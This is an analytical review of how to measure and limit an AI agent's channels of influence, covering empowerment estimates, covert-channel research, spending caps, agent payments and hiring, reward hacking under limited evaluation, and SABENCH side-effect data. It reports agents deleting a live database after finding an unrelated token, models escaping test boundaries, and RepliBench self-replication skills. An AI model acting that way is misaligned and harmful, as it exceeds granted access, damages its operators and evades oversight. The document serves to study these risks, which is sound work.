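In a small game, researchers can estimate these probabilities by counting how often each action leads to each state. Counting doesn't work for agents that read text, because "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" would count as different states. Song and colleagues therefore built an estimator called EELMA. It turns each observation and action from recorded runs into a short list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then trains small neural networks to recognise which later observation belongs to the same run as a given earlier one, when the alternatives come from other runs.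 The estimate is the average difference between the networks' scores with and without information about the agent's action. If the action makes the right match much easier to recognise, it had a lot of influence on what followed.

Song and colleagues checked EELMA on text versions of two games, a five-by-five grid with boxes and the Tower of Hanoi disk puzzle, for which they could calculate the true empowerment values. The estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with the true values, where 1 means an identical ordering of the states. In the grid, an agent shut in by fixed boxes had almost no empowerment, an agent with an open route had more, and one that could push the boxes had the most. When the researchers reworded the grid descriptions, counting was off by about 0.30 bits and EELMA by about 0.05.

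A high rank correlation doesn't guarantee that the values are right. EELMA can be biased when it compares each match with too few alternatives, and it sometimes gives individual actions a negative score, though the true quantity can't be negative.

The evidence from realistic tasks is more mixed. Song and colleagues tested four models, all now well behind the frontier, on WebArena, a set of simulated websites. On three of the four sites, models with higher empowerment did better, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. Empowerment didn't track performance on a shopping site, perhaps because the tasks there depended on reasoning about prices. The correlation across all four sites together was only 0.39. On τ-bench, a customer-service test, empowerment rose with model size on airline tasks. It fell with model size on retail tasks because small models invented invalid tool calls and EELMA counted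 the variety of error messages as influence.

These correlations are about whether empowerment predicts competence, but one of the anomalies is more useful for counting channels. On the simulated Reddit site, a Qwen model scored high on empowerment but did badly at its tasks, and 40% of its runs had gone to external websites such as the real Reddit. Song and colleagues regard the score as inflated, which is fair if the aim is to measure skill. But the agent had reached something outside the simulation, which is relevant to finding open channels.

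In another experiment, the researchers removed an agent's automatic login to a shop's administration page, so it had to find the username and password on a hidden page. GPT-4o with a short memory logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid credentials scored 0.27 bits on average, while typing invalid ones scored −0.09. This suggests that a monitor could also use a jump in empowerment as a sign that an agent has gained access to something, even if nobody had listed that kind of access in advance.

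The number of bits still doesn't tell us the number of channels. A dial with 16 settings can carry four bits, and so can four independent on-off switches, but the dial needs one lock and the switches need four. Bits also don't measure harm. The choice of whether to delete a database carries at most one bit, while the choice of shade for a web page's background could carry ten.

Another drawback of effective empowerment is that it depends on the agent's habits. An agent that deletes the backups whenever it can scores zero for that choice, because anyone who knows the state can predict the action. Channel capacity doesn't have this problem, and Song and colleagues could calculate it in their games, but it is much harder to calculate for an agent on the open web. Effective empowerment also depends on the agent's skill. When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason in writing before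 acting, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01 in the same grid.

The measure also doesn't capture indirect influence on what other people believe and decide, as Song and colleagues acknowledge. An agent that negotiates with suppliers by email could have most of its influence this way.

### Lists of channels in computer security

Computer security researchers have been trying to make complete lists of channels for more than fifty years. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run someone else's program on private data without the program passing the data to the program's owner. The program might write the data to a file that its owner can read, or send a message. It might also encode data in the bill for its services, in whether a certain file is locked, or in how heavily it uses the machine, which another program could detect as a slowdown.

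Lampson thought the number of such channels in an operating system was surprisingly large but finite, and that securing the system required listing and blocking every one. He doubted there would ever be a rigorous way to find every channel in even a moderately complex system. For the sake of argument, he treated his own examples as a sufficient list because they covered every possibility he could think of.

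Ten years later, Kemmerer's *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* made the search more systematic. The analyst draws a table with a row for each attribute of every resource that programs share, such as whether a file is locked, and a column for each operation the system offers, then marks in each cell whether the operation reads the attribute, changes it, or both. An attribute can carry a hidden message only if one program can change it and another can detect the change, so the analyst can ignore any row that doesn't have both a read and a change marked. The analyst also adds marks for indirect effects. For example, an operation that reads an attribute may reveal something about passwords if another operation set that attribute using a password file.

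Kemmerer tried this on a toy system with eight operations on files. Only five attributes had both marks, and two of them could leak information. He then gave programs a clock and one more operation, which let a program give up its turn on the processor early. This created a new channel, because a program could send a message by varying the length of its turns. Under ideal conditions, the channel could carry about 6,400 bits a second.

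Kemmerer said that the method increases confidence that an analyst has found every channel but does not guarantee it. The table narrows the search, but working out whether two programs could use an attribute to communicate still takes imagination. The table also depends on the description of the system. Kemmerer's table had ten rows when he worked from a description in English and seven when he used a formal specification of the same system. The specification dropped some attributes that never change but included one that the English description had missed. He warned that neither kind of description can uncover every channel, so analysts also have to examine the program code.

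Formal proof ran into the same difficulty. In *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, Millen recalls proving that the core of an experimental operating system satisfied the leading security model of the day. At a meeting just afterwards, the system's designer explained how a program could leak secrets by using up the disk quota, which less privileged programs could detect. The proof was correct, but the model did not cover this kind of channel. Some other methods instead reported channels that didn't exist.

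Researchers later argued that combining Kemmerer's table with a separate method for timing channels could in principle find every channel in a system. But any such result applies only to the system as described, and a channel can run through something the description leaves out. This work uncovered many channels nobody had noticed, though it gives little reason to think that anyone has ever listed every channel in a large working system.

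This is discouraging for protected lists, because confinement looks easier in some respects. It concerns one kind of harm, data leaks, and Kemmerer's analysis covered a single processor with a fixed set of operations. An agent on the open internet can affect many attributes through services that other people change every day.

Confinement is harder in another respect, though, because a leak can be serious even through a tiny channel. A program that leaks one bit a second can give away a 512-bit encryption key, Millen's example, in less than nine minutes. Many of the things a company wants to protect from its agent can tolerate small changes, so missing a channel that has only small effects on them does little harm.

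Security researchers also found ways to limit leaks without listing every channel. Lampson noted that forbidding a program to call any other program would be enough to confine it, although he considered this impractical. A more practical option was to accept some leakage and limit how much information a channel can carry. A spending cap similarly limits how much money an agent can use.

Manadhata and Wing's attack surface metric (2011) is designed for comparison rather than completeness. It adds up the ways that outsiders can send data into a program or get data out, and weights each by the damage an attacker could do with it relative to the effort of gaining access. This gives three totals, for the program's methods, its communication channels and its stored data. Developers can use the totals to check whether a new version exposes more than the last one, but the totals don't measure how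 many flaws either version has.

### What a different description would change

Each of these numbers depends on which attributes the analyst chooses and how finely the analyst divides them. If a company replaces "site speed" with the speed in each of forty countries, and the agent can change each country's servers separately, the rank can rise by 39 without any change in what the agent can do. Empowerment rises if the analyst treats two error messages as different states. So a statement like "this environment has twelve channels" means little without a list of attributes and a level of detail.

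Rank doesn't change when the analyst switches from dollars to cents, and it can't fall when the analyst replaces an average with the separate figures that make it up. The rank from a coarse description is therefore a lower bound on the rank from a finer one.

Rank can't fall when an agent gains an ability and keeps its old ones, because the agent can still reach every outcome it could reach before. Channel capacity has the same property, but the other measures don't.

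| Measure | What can change it when the agent's abilities stay the same | Can it fall when the agent gains an ability? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of tools | Packaging the same abilities differently | Yes, if one command shell replaces fifty narrow tools |
| Rank | Splitting or merging attributes | No |
| Participation ratio | Units, and the agent's habits | Yes, if the new channel dominates the others |
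| Effective empowerment | The agent's habits, and what counts as a different state | Yes, if the agent always uses the new ability |
| Channel capacity | What counts as a different state | No |

The participation ratio can mislead badly because it can fall when an agent gains a channel, making the environment appear simpler even though the agent can do more. For example, an agent with four channels of equal variance has a ratio of 4. If it gains a fifth channel with ten times the variance of each of the others, the ratio drops to 1.9.

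If an agent can do everything in open deployment that it can do in a sandbox, the rank in deployment is at least as high, whatever list of attributes the analyst uses for both. How much higher it is depends on the list. The comparison fails if the sandbox allows something that deployment forbids. For example, designers may let an agent delete anything in a disposable copy of an account but give it read-only access to the live account.

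A company can test whether its protected list is long enough without counting anything. It can enforce the list, reward the agent for lowering the bill, and check whether anything else got worse. If something did, the list is too short, however finely anyone divides the other attributes. Good results are weaker evidence, since the agent may have damaged something that nobody measured or may not yet have found the channel that would lower the bill most.

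## Which resources can an agent with internet, code, compute and money draw on?

An agent with internet access, a command shell, rented computers and a budget can draw on much more than these four resources, because it can use each of them to get others. It can spend money on servers, open accounts over the internet, and write code that gives it new tools. Counting its channels therefore starts with listing what it can reach and how easily it can turn one resource into another.

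### Six kinds of resource

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) compiled an inventory of this kind in *Beyond Direct Access* for ResourceHijackBench, a security benchmark for agents. They based it on psychological and sociological theories of what people value, exchange and accumulate, so it includes things engineers might not think of as resources, such as reputation.

| Category | What it includes | In the cloud-bill example |
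| --- | --- | --- |
| Material | Processors, memory, storage, bandwidth | The agent runs tests on the company's servers |
| Condition | Keys, tokens and permissions that give access | It uses an access token to resize servers |
| Energy | Quotas, time and budgets that run down | It spends the cloud budget on a long contract |
| Social and symbolic | Identity, trust, authority | It writes to suppliers in the company's name |
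| Information and knowledge | Private code, internal documents, stored memories | It reads supplier contracts to find a way out of them |
| Interaction | Chat, email, approval procedures | It asks the finance manager to approve a deal |

The table's six categories work well as a checklist, but they are not a count of independent channels. Zeng and colleagues fixed the categories in advance so that the test cases they generated with a language model would cover a wide range of resources. They did not test whether the categories are independent or whether anything falls outside them.

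The test of independence has to apply to particular resources rather than categories, because resources in different categories can depend on the same channel. If the cloud-bill agent holds an administrator's key, it can start servers, use up the budget and read stored documents, but it loses all three abilities if the company cancels the key. Resources in the same category can also depend on separate channels. Two tokens for unrelated systems are both "condition" resources, but cancelling one leaves the other working.

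### How one budget can cover many resources

Money can buy resources in several of these categories, so a company might hope to control them all by controlling the agent's spending. Economists showed long ago when this works.

In *Value and Capital* (1939), Hicks considers a consumer who divides an income between bread and everything else. He shows that an economist studying the demand for bread can treat all the other goods as one commodity, purchasing power, as long as their prices relative to one another stay the same. He compares this to the way economists treat potatoes as one good, although people roast some and boil others. Economists call the result the Hicks composite commodity theorem.

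Suppose a server costs an agent $2 an hour, a dataset costs $50, and a worker costs $25 for a small job. An agent that uses *s* server-hours, *d* datasets and *w* workers spends

2*s* + 50*d* + 25*w*.

If all three prices double, the total doubles too, and a worker still costs half as much as a dataset. As long as the relative prices stay the same, the total alone measures how much purchasing power the agent has used. A cap of $300 limits the agent to 150 server-hours, six datasets, twelve workers, or a mix that costs no more than $300.

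The same cap limits web domains, advertisements and anything else with a price, including things the designers never thought of. Most other protections cover only what somebody has listed.

However, the cap does this for only one attribute, cash, by limiting how far the bank balance can fall. Hicks notes in a footnote that which goods an economist treats as one commodity must depend on the problem. $50 of server time and $50 of labour are the same to a company worried about cash, but very different to one worried about side effects, because a worker can visit a supplier's office or repeat a confidential figure to a friend, and a rented server can do neither.

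Money can therefore reduce the number of inputs a company has to control while widening the range of side effects. Suppose the company gives its agent separate quotas for servers, data and labour, worth $100 each, and the agent cannot swap one for another. The company has three inputs to control, and the agent can hire at most four workers. If the company replaces the quotas with a single budget of $300, it has only one input to control, but the agent can hire twelve workers or buy something that none of the quotas covered, such as an advertising campaign. Like the number of servers in the earlier example of waiting times, the budget is a single control that moves outcomes in more than one direction. The company can stop every purchase by cutting the budget to zero, but with any larger budget the agent decides what to buy.

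### What a spending cap doesn't limit

Hicks's condition often fails. Minagawa et al. (2019) argue in *Price effects on compound commodities* that prices within a group of goods commonly change by different proportions. Suppose the price of servers halves and wages stay the same. The agent can now get 300 server-hours for its $300. The cap still protects the company's cash as well as before, but if the designers chose $300 to limit the agent's computing power, the agent can now buy twice as much as they planned for.

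A spending limit does not restrict an agent's use of free resources at all. Free accounts are the simplest example. When Cloudflare announced that agents could open accounts and buy services, it also offered $100,000 in credits to every new startup that incorporates through Stripe. At Stripe's default limit of $100 a month, an agent would need more than 80 years to spend that much. The offer is for companies, but an agent working for one of them could use the credits without making a payment.

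Trust is harder to price. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) describes online marketplaces, such as ClawGig, where agents take on paid work. New agents can join cheaply and the platforms do little to verify them, so clients struggle to tell whether an agent is reliable until it has a substantial record of work, which it can't simply buy. But an agent that writes to suppliers from its company's address can, without spending anything, use or damage a reputation that the company took years to earn.

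These marketplaces also weaken a cap because an agent that earns money there may be able to spend more than its owner gave it, unless the owner controls the account that receives the earnings.

An agent can also use credentials it finds without paying for them. PocketOS's founder said the agent that deleted the company's live database had searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Other people's machines are also free to an agent that can get into them. OpenAI has reported that some of its models reached the public internet during external security tests, beyond the boundaries the testers intended.

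The cloud-bill agent might have access to eight resources in all.

| Resource | Price to the agent | What could limit it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rented servers | Market price | Spending cap |
| Paid use of other AI models | Market price | Spending cap |
| Datasets | Market price | Spending cap |
| Hired workers | Market price | Spending cap |
| Free accounts with other providers | None | A rule against opening accounts |
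| An access token left in a file | None | Narrower permissions for the token |
| The company's name | None | Human approval of outgoing messages |
| Internal documents | None | Restrictions on what the agent can read |

One cap replaces four separate limits, so the company needs five limits instead of eight. Blocking the agent's internet access would reduce that number further, because it would stop the purchases, the free accounts and the outgoing messages together. But it would also remove most of the reasons for deploying the agent.

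### Tokens, money and risk

Even for resources that have a price, the amount an agent spends is a poor guide to how much harm it could do. In *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, a survey of research on what agents cost to run, Liu and Li (2026) describe each step an agent takes by three numbers that they treat as independent: the resources it uses, such as tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes), the money it costs, and the risk it creates. The same number of tokens costs different amounts with different providers. Reading a record can take as many tokens as overwriting it, although only overwriting can destroy anything.

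The survey draws this conclusion from other studies and does not measure how closely the three numbers are correlated. "Independent" seems too strong for tokens and money. Within one deployment, where the price per token is fixed, doubling an agent's token use doubles its token bill, which again meets Hicks's condition. The case for treating risk separately is much stronger. Coding agents use many of their tokens to reread their earlier work, which is expensive but harmless, while the agent at PocketOS deleted a company's database and backups with one command. A company that monitors its agent's token use and bill is therefore largely measuring the same thing twice, and could easily miss a destructive command.

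### The supply of tools

Stein's census of public agent tools gives the broadest picture of what agents can now connect to. It covers tools built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking agents to other software. Developers package these tools in programs called MCP servers. A calendar server, for example, might contain one tool that reads appointments and another that changes them.

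Stein, a researcher at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), searched the code-sharing site GitHub and a registry called Smithery, and found 73,338 possible servers. After removing duplicates, servers that no GitHub user had starred, and entries that were not servers, Stein had 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools. A language model sorted the tools into those that read, those that reason and those that act. Fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model on 81% of them.

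Tools that let an agent act make up only 36% of the tools developers have published, but they accounted for 65% of downloads by the end of the census. Among servers from registered companies, their share of downloads rose from 21% to 71% in sixteen months, so hobbyists do not explain the trend. Over the same period, general-purpose tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, and servers that let an agent act made up 94% of general-purpose server downloads. Tools for reading data are mostly narrow. The growth has therefore come mainly from general-purpose tools, whose channels are the hardest to count.

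The number of servers that can make payments rose 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Public tools of every kind increased by about the same factor, so developers were not especially favouring payments. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* sorted more than 1,000 finance servers into five levels by how much they let an agent do alone. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new servers let agents carry out transactions instead of only reading and analysing data.

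AI-assisted servers rose from 6% to 62% of new servers, which suggests that agents can also add to the supply of tools. Stein counted a server as AI-assisted if its public history contained at least one of several signs, such as a change that listed a coding agent as co-author or a settings file for an AI coding tool. This method misses unlabelled help, so the true figures are probably higher. But it measures only help with writing code. A person may still have had the idea for the tool, directed the work and published the result, so the figures are not evidence that agents are deciding for themselves to build new tools.

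It does show that coding agents can do the work. Whether a tool that an agent writes for itself opens a new channel depends on what the agent can access. An agent with no credentials for the payroll system can write a payroll tool but can't pay anyone with it. If the agent can get the credentials, though, not having a payroll tool offers little protection.

The census omits companies' private tools, so it understates what is available. Stein could match only 3,854 of the servers to download figures. Those figures leave out servers that agents use remotely, and they count each installation as one use of every tool on the server, so a tool for deleting files counts as much as a tool for listing them on the same server. Stein warns that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out. The shift towards acting is large enough to be believable, but the 65% does not measure the share of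 agents' steps that change something.

### What agents have managed to obtain

AISI built RepliBench to find out what agents can obtain when they try, not just what their tools might let them reach. It tests the skills an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet. In some tasks, a model has to pass financial services' identity checks or buy computing power from a cloud provider.

AISI reports results for 11 of the 20 tests. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The leading models did best at obtaining computing power and money, and worse at copying themselves onto the new machines and keeping their access.

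The tasks are simplified versions of the real ones, and an agent outside the laboratory would have to complete several in a row without anyone noticing. If it had a 60% chance at each of four independent steps, it would complete all four only 13% of the time. But these results are more than a year old, and models have improved a lot since. The order of difficulty may be more informative about access to resources than the scores are, because an agent that only needs computing power or money for its task can stop after the stages that models found easiest.

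Payment companies have meanwhile been deliberately making those stages easier. Vorniceanu (2026), in *The road to agentic commerce*, traces the change to November 2024, when Stripe released software that lets agents issue and use virtual payment cards. PayPal, Mastercard and Visa announced systems for agents in April 2025. Vorniceanu also cites the research firm Forrester, which argued in late 2025 that truly agentic payments did not yet exist because people still had to step in.

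That was less true by the following April. In the system Cloudflare built with Stripe, an agent can look up a catalogue of services from many providers, choose one, pay for it and receive a key to use it. The user has to log in to Stripe and accept the terms, but doesn't need to know which services exist, and the people who write the agent's protected list may not know either.

It is hard to tell how much agents buy. The best public records come from x402, a system that lets software pay for data or computing power one request at a time. A website replies to a request with a price, the agent signs a payment in a digital currency tied to the dollar, and an intermediary records it on a public blockchain. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, a summary of research the company funded, reports a total of about $15 million across 109.6 million payments between May 2025 and April 2026, excluding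 activity the researchers identified as fake or as testing.

Ling, Zhou and colleagues (*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, 2026) are much less sure that this is real demand. They examined 136.7 million x402 payments, worth $44.1 million in total, made on the Base blockchain over 280 days. In 21% of the payments, money went from a wallet to itself or circulated in a closed loop. Another 64% stayed within a group of linked wallets, which might belong to one operator or to customers of the same service. Only 15% reached a wallet outside any group they could identify.

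Genuine spending was at least $187,861, which demonstrably reached services the researchers could name, and at most $20.3 million, because the rest was provably fictitious. It is unclear whether agents spent even the $187,861, because the blockchain doesn't record who or what controls a wallet.

The number of listings in the catalogue of things for sale through x402 is also a poor measure of the number of channels. Ling and colleagues found 25,163 resources on offer through Base, but the payments for all of them would go to 811 recipients. Two bulk publishers had produced 77% of the listings. Only 249 recipients had ever earned at least $10, and barely half of the 910 websites behind the listings still responded with a request for payment. The number of recipients is not a reliable count of channels either, since one recipient may sell several unrelated services.

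Agents can also hire people. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that this gives the agent the physical abilities of whoever it hires, such as driving a car, moving objects and meeting people face to face. Software permissions don't directly cover these abilities.

RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026, exists for AI agents to hire people. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected all 303 job posts that were publicly visible there on one day that month. The median pay was $25 per worker. About a third of the posts (32.7%) came through interfaces meant for software, though a person may have been directing the software.

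Workers seemed easy to find. The platform reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks, and the median post attracted 29 applications. There is much less evidence that work was finished. Requesters had marked only 37 of the posts as completed, and 35 of those had no record of anyone filling the job. Applicants also had no reliable way to tell whether an agent was hiring them, because the platform labelled 300 of the 303 posters as human, including every one that had used a software interface.

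A shop in San Francisco is better evidence that an agent can turn money into labour. In spring 2026, the startup Andon Labs gave Luna, an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude models, $100,000, a company credit card and internet access, and told it to open a profitable store. The Indian Express' *AI hiring humans?* (2026) reports that within five minutes, according to the company, the agent had created profiles on three websites, uploaded the firm's articles of incorporation to prove the business was real, and advertised for staff. It then chose the stock, found contractors to paint the shop, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two people.

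Money alone was not enough, even here. The articles of incorporation are a social resource in Zeng and colleagues' sense, and the agent had them only because people had founded a company. People at Andon Labs also signed the lease and helped with permits. The three-year lease costs $7,500 a month, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). That comes to $270,000, nearly three times the agent's starting budget, so the budget was a poor measure of the resources people had committed to the project.

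The agent also needed a lot of steering. Mint's *In a first, AI boss sacks employee at San Francisco retail store* (2026) reports that the agent wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it, while one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. The agent recommended dismissal only after an Andon Labs staff member asked whether the employee was really the right fit, which the company's chief executive admitted was a leading question.

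By then, the shop's bank balance had fallen to $61,186. The budget kept the agent from losing much more than $100,000 of the company's cash, but it did not protect the job applicants who reportedly didn't realise they were talking to an AI, or the employee whose job depended on a policy the agent had forgotten. The staff had other protections. According to The Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (2026), Andon Labs formally employs everyone the agent hires, guarantees their pay, and had people review the dismissal before carrying it out.

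## Do side effects multiply when tools are combined?

Stein counted a 36-fold increase in public agent tools over thirteen months. If each tool added a fixed number of side effects, an agent with access to every tool would need a protected list 36 times as long. If each pair of tools also added a side effect, the list would need to be about 1,300 times as long, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of tools.

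Jiacheng Wang and Jinbin Huang argue for the faster kind of growth in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They conclude that reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score without doing what people want, gets worse without limit as agents gain tools. If they are right about how tools interact, evaluators will be able to test a shrinking share of the combinations. Even then, the harm wouldn't necessarily keep growing, and no published experiment seems to have found growth of this kind.

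### The argument from pairs

Wang and Huang start from five axioms. An agent's work can be good or bad in at least two respects, which they call quality dimensions. Any evaluation covers fewer dimensions than there are. The agent responds to the way people evaluate it, and it has a limited amount of effort to divide among the dimensions. The fifth axiom is about tools. An agent with *T* tools has at least

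*T* + *aT*(*T* − 1)/2

quality dimensions, where *T*(*T* − 1)/2 is the number of pairs of tools and *a* is the fraction of pairs that interact. Each tool adds one dimension, which is whether the agent used it correctly. Each interacting pair adds another, such as whether the output of one tool was suitable input for the other. The cloud-bill agent might read a usage report correctly and resize a server correctly, but resize a different server from the one in the report.

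Proposition 1 follows from the first four axioms. It describes an agent that cares partly about its evaluation, with weight λ between 0 and 1, and partly about what people want. Such an agent puts no more effort than is ideal into the unevaluated dimensions, and usually less. The result is worse than the best the same total effort could achieve.

According to Proposition 2, the evaluated share of dimensions tends to zero as *T* grows, provided that spending on evaluation grows more slowly than *T*² (part a). Equivalently, the unevaluated share tends to one (part b). Distortion, the gap between what the agent does and what would be ideal, eventually exceeds that of any system with a fixed unevaluated share (part c).

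Wang and Huang expect spending to grow slowly enough because each new tool costs about the same to connect as the last but more to test, since it has to be tested with every tool already there. The fifth tool needs tests with four others, while the fiftieth needs tests with 49. Suppose that half of all pairs interact (*a* = 0.5) and that evaluators cover one dimension per tool.

| Tools | Quality dimensions | Evaluated dimensions | Share evaluated |
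| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| 50 | about 663 | 50 | 7.5% |
| 500 | 62,875 | 500 | 0.8% |

Parts (a) and (b) follow from the axioms. The count includes only pairs, so it may be too low. Fifty tools form 1,225 pairs but 19,600 groups of three, so the evaluated share would fall faster if larger groups had effects of their own.

### Do pairs of tools create independent dimensions?

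The quadratic growth depends on *a* staying the same as the agent gains tools. Wang and Huang defend the axiom by arguing that if no tools interacted, giving an agent several would have no advantage. But this shows only that some tools interact, not that a fixed fraction of all pairs do. A company's calendar tool probably interacts with its email tool and hardly at all with its tool for resizing images. Suppose each tool interacts with five others, however many the agent has. That gives 2.5 interacting pairs per tool, or 3.5 dimensions per tool once the tool's own dimension is included, so evaluators who cover one dimension per tool always cover 29% of the total.

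Some combinations do make new effects possible. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that two agents can together reach a forbidden result that neither can reach alone. The proof needs only three capabilities, one of which becomes available when the other two are both present. Suppose one agent can read supplier contracts but can't send messages, and another can send email but can't read the contracts. Together they can tell one supplier what another charges. Spera acknowledges that logicians and security researchers have known about effects like this for decades.

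Spera also examined 900 recorded runs from two public collections of multi-tool tasks. In 42.6% of them, some step needed two or more other capabilities at once. The figure is provisional because it relies partly on an automatic rule for spotting such steps, and Spera had yet to finish checks on two further datasets. It also counts ordinary, mostly harmless dependencies, as in Spera's example of a travel agent that needs both a price and a visa check to book a flight.

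If a company knows which capabilities enable which others, a program can quickly work out everything the agent can reach and compare that with a list of forbidden results. The company can put the leak of a supplier's prices on the list without identifying any of the combinations of capabilities that could cause it. The difficulty is knowing all the links between capabilities, and Kemmerer's and Millen's experience with hidden channels suggests that people's descriptions of a system often leave some out.

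The fifth axiom also requires very little independence, only that the dimensions of two tools taken separately don't fully determine the dimension of the pair. Many pair dimensions could satisfy this and still be near-duplicates. Wang and Huang accept that correlation weakens their result, because effort on an evaluated dimension also improves unevaluated ones that depend on the same work, but they reply that some neglect remains unless the correlation is perfect. That is a fair defence of Proposition 1, which needs only one neglected dimension. But Proposition 2 needs the number of dimensions that evaluators must cover separately to grow quadratically, and strong correlations could prevent this.

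Their reply to another objection has the same weakness. They concede that the number of dimensions depends on how an analyst divides up quality, but say their results hold as long as evaluators cover fewer dimensions than there are. This protects only Proposition 1, because an analyst who groups the pair dimensions coarsely enough can make the total grow in proportion to the number of tools.

Quality dimensions also differ from channels, because several channels can affect the same dimension. The cloud-bill agent in the earlier example affects five attributes, so it has at most five independent directions, even with 500 tools. It could slow down the website by shrinking the wrong server after misreading either a usage report or a traffic forecast. These faults involve two different pairs of tools, but one protection for site speed covers both. Combining tools can still let the agent affect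 an attribute it couldn't affect before, as with the suppliers' prices.

### Does a smaller evaluated share mean more harm?

For part (c), Wang and Huang use Proposition 1 to show that distortion rises as the evaluated share falls. But Proposition 1 only compares an agent with the ideal for a given share, not one share with another. In a simple case of their own model, distortion can fall as the share falls.

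Suppose that every dimension matters equally, that quality in each is the square root of the effort the agent puts into it, and that evaluators reward each dimension they cover at its true value. If λ is 0.5, the agent gives an evaluated dimension a weight of 1 and an unevaluated one a weight of 0.5. With square roots, the best effort is proportional to the square of the weight, so an unevaluated dimension gets a quarter as much effort as an evaluated one. If evaluators cover a share *k* of the dimensions, the agent achieves

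(1 + *k*)/√(1 + 3*k*)

of the best possible total. The table gives the percentage that people lose, with the same number of dimensions as before, for this agent and for two that care more about their evaluation.

| Tools | Share evaluated | Loss if λ = 0.5 | Loss if λ = 0.9 | Loss if λ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 50% | 5.1% | 22.6% | 29.3% |
| 50 | 7.5% | 2.9% | 42.3% | 72.5% |
| 500 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 19.8% | 91.1% |

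When λ is 0.5, people lose a smaller share of the total with 500 tools than with five, because the agent has few evaluated dimensions to divert its effort into and each soon stops being worth more effort. If evaluators covered nothing, the agent would be guided only by its concern for what people want and would divide its effort perfectly. The absolute loss rises with the number of tools, but for a fixed total effort it never exceeds a certain limit, so part (c) doesn't follow.

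The losses in the table keep rising only when λ is 1, meaning the agent gives weight only to its evaluation. Wang and Huang exclude this case, though it is closest to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's agent, which optimises only its proxy. The harm from extra tools therefore depends heavily on whether training has made the agent give any weight to things nobody checks.

The model also covers neglect better than damage. In the model, the worst an agent can do to a dimension is put no effort into it, which leaves its quality at zero. Deleting a live database is worse than neglecting it, but the model can't represent the difference.

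### Is a single score always a poor evaluator?

A person or another model can review everything an agent did and give it one overall score instead of examining each dimension separately. Wang and Huang argue that a single score is only one dimension of feedback, however sophisticated the evaluator, so it can push the agent in only one direction and leaves every other direction unconstrained. On this view, a single score for the agent with 50 tools would cover one dimension out of 663.

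This confuses the number of scores with the number of things that affect a score. If the score were exactly the weighted sum that Wang and Huang use to represent what people want, an agent that maximised this single number would do the best possible work, without distortion. The agent could still move in any direction that left the score unchanged, but people would have no reason to mind. In Wang and Huang's model, the agent always maximises a single weighted sum, and distortion comes from the dimensions that this sum leaves out or weighs wrongly.

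No real evaluator can produce a perfect score, and one who reads a long record of an agent's work may well miss a bad combination. We need experiments to find out how often this happens, and can't infer it just from the fact that the evaluator gives one number.

Wang and Huang also assume that each dimension takes evaluators at least some fixed amount of effort, but one general check can cover combinations that nobody thought of. The program that grades SABENCH, the benchmark behind *Task Success Is Not Enough*, flags an unauthorised comment on a ticket whether the agent used one tool or three. The amount of checking grows with the number of changes the agent makes, not the number of pairs of tools, although people must first write down what each task authorises.

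### Unauthorised changes in linked records

SABENCH also provides some of the best data on side effects in work that spans several tools. Unauthorised changes occurred in 15.2% of runs overall, but the rate varied widely by type of task. SABENCH sorts its 201 tasks into four groups by how their records are connected. In one group, the record the agent had to change stood largely alone. In another, it belonged to a linked set, such as a series of recurring meetings or an email thread. In the other two, related records were spread across tools, or a change could reach contacts outside the company.

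The paper reports the rates for all tasks and for ambiguous requests. The rates for clear requests can be calculated from these and the number of tasks in each group.

| How the records were connected | All tasks | Ambiguous requests | Clear requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largely separate | 9.4% | 10.6% | 9.1% |
| Within reach of outside contacts | 11.0% | 16.7% | 9.1% |
| Linked to each other | 22.1% | 76.1% | 8.5% |
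| Spread across tools | 21.0% | 62.2% | 6.9% |

Agents made unauthorised changes about twice as often when records were linked or spread across tools. *Task Success Is Not Enough* describes this as an association, not an effect of the connections. The groups contain different tasks, rather than versions of the same task that differ only in how records are connected. The groups also overlap, since a linked series of meetings may include outside partners, but each task has only one label. The size of the difference is uncertain because the tasks come from just 47 templates. The estimate is 11.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2.0 to 20.8.

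The last column shows that when the request was clear, unauthorised changes were no more common in linked or scattered records than elsewhere. The whole difference comes from ambiguous requests, such as a request to forward Alice's email about the third-quarter plan when the thread contains two emails from Alice with that subject. SABENCH suggests that ambiguity is harder to handle when it is embedded in linked records. That would be a good reason to make agents ask more questions, but it isn't evidence that each pair of tools brings new side effects. The agents had the same three tools in every task, so SABENCH can't show what happens when the number of tools changes.

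The rate of unauthorised changes ranged from 5.5% of runs for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Skill at the tasks doesn't explain this. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 achieved the user's goal about equally often (87.6% and 88.1% of runs), but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in only 7.5%. Every model had access to the same channels, so the number of channels can't explain the difference either. The number of channels limits which changes an agent can make, but how often it makes them depends on the model.

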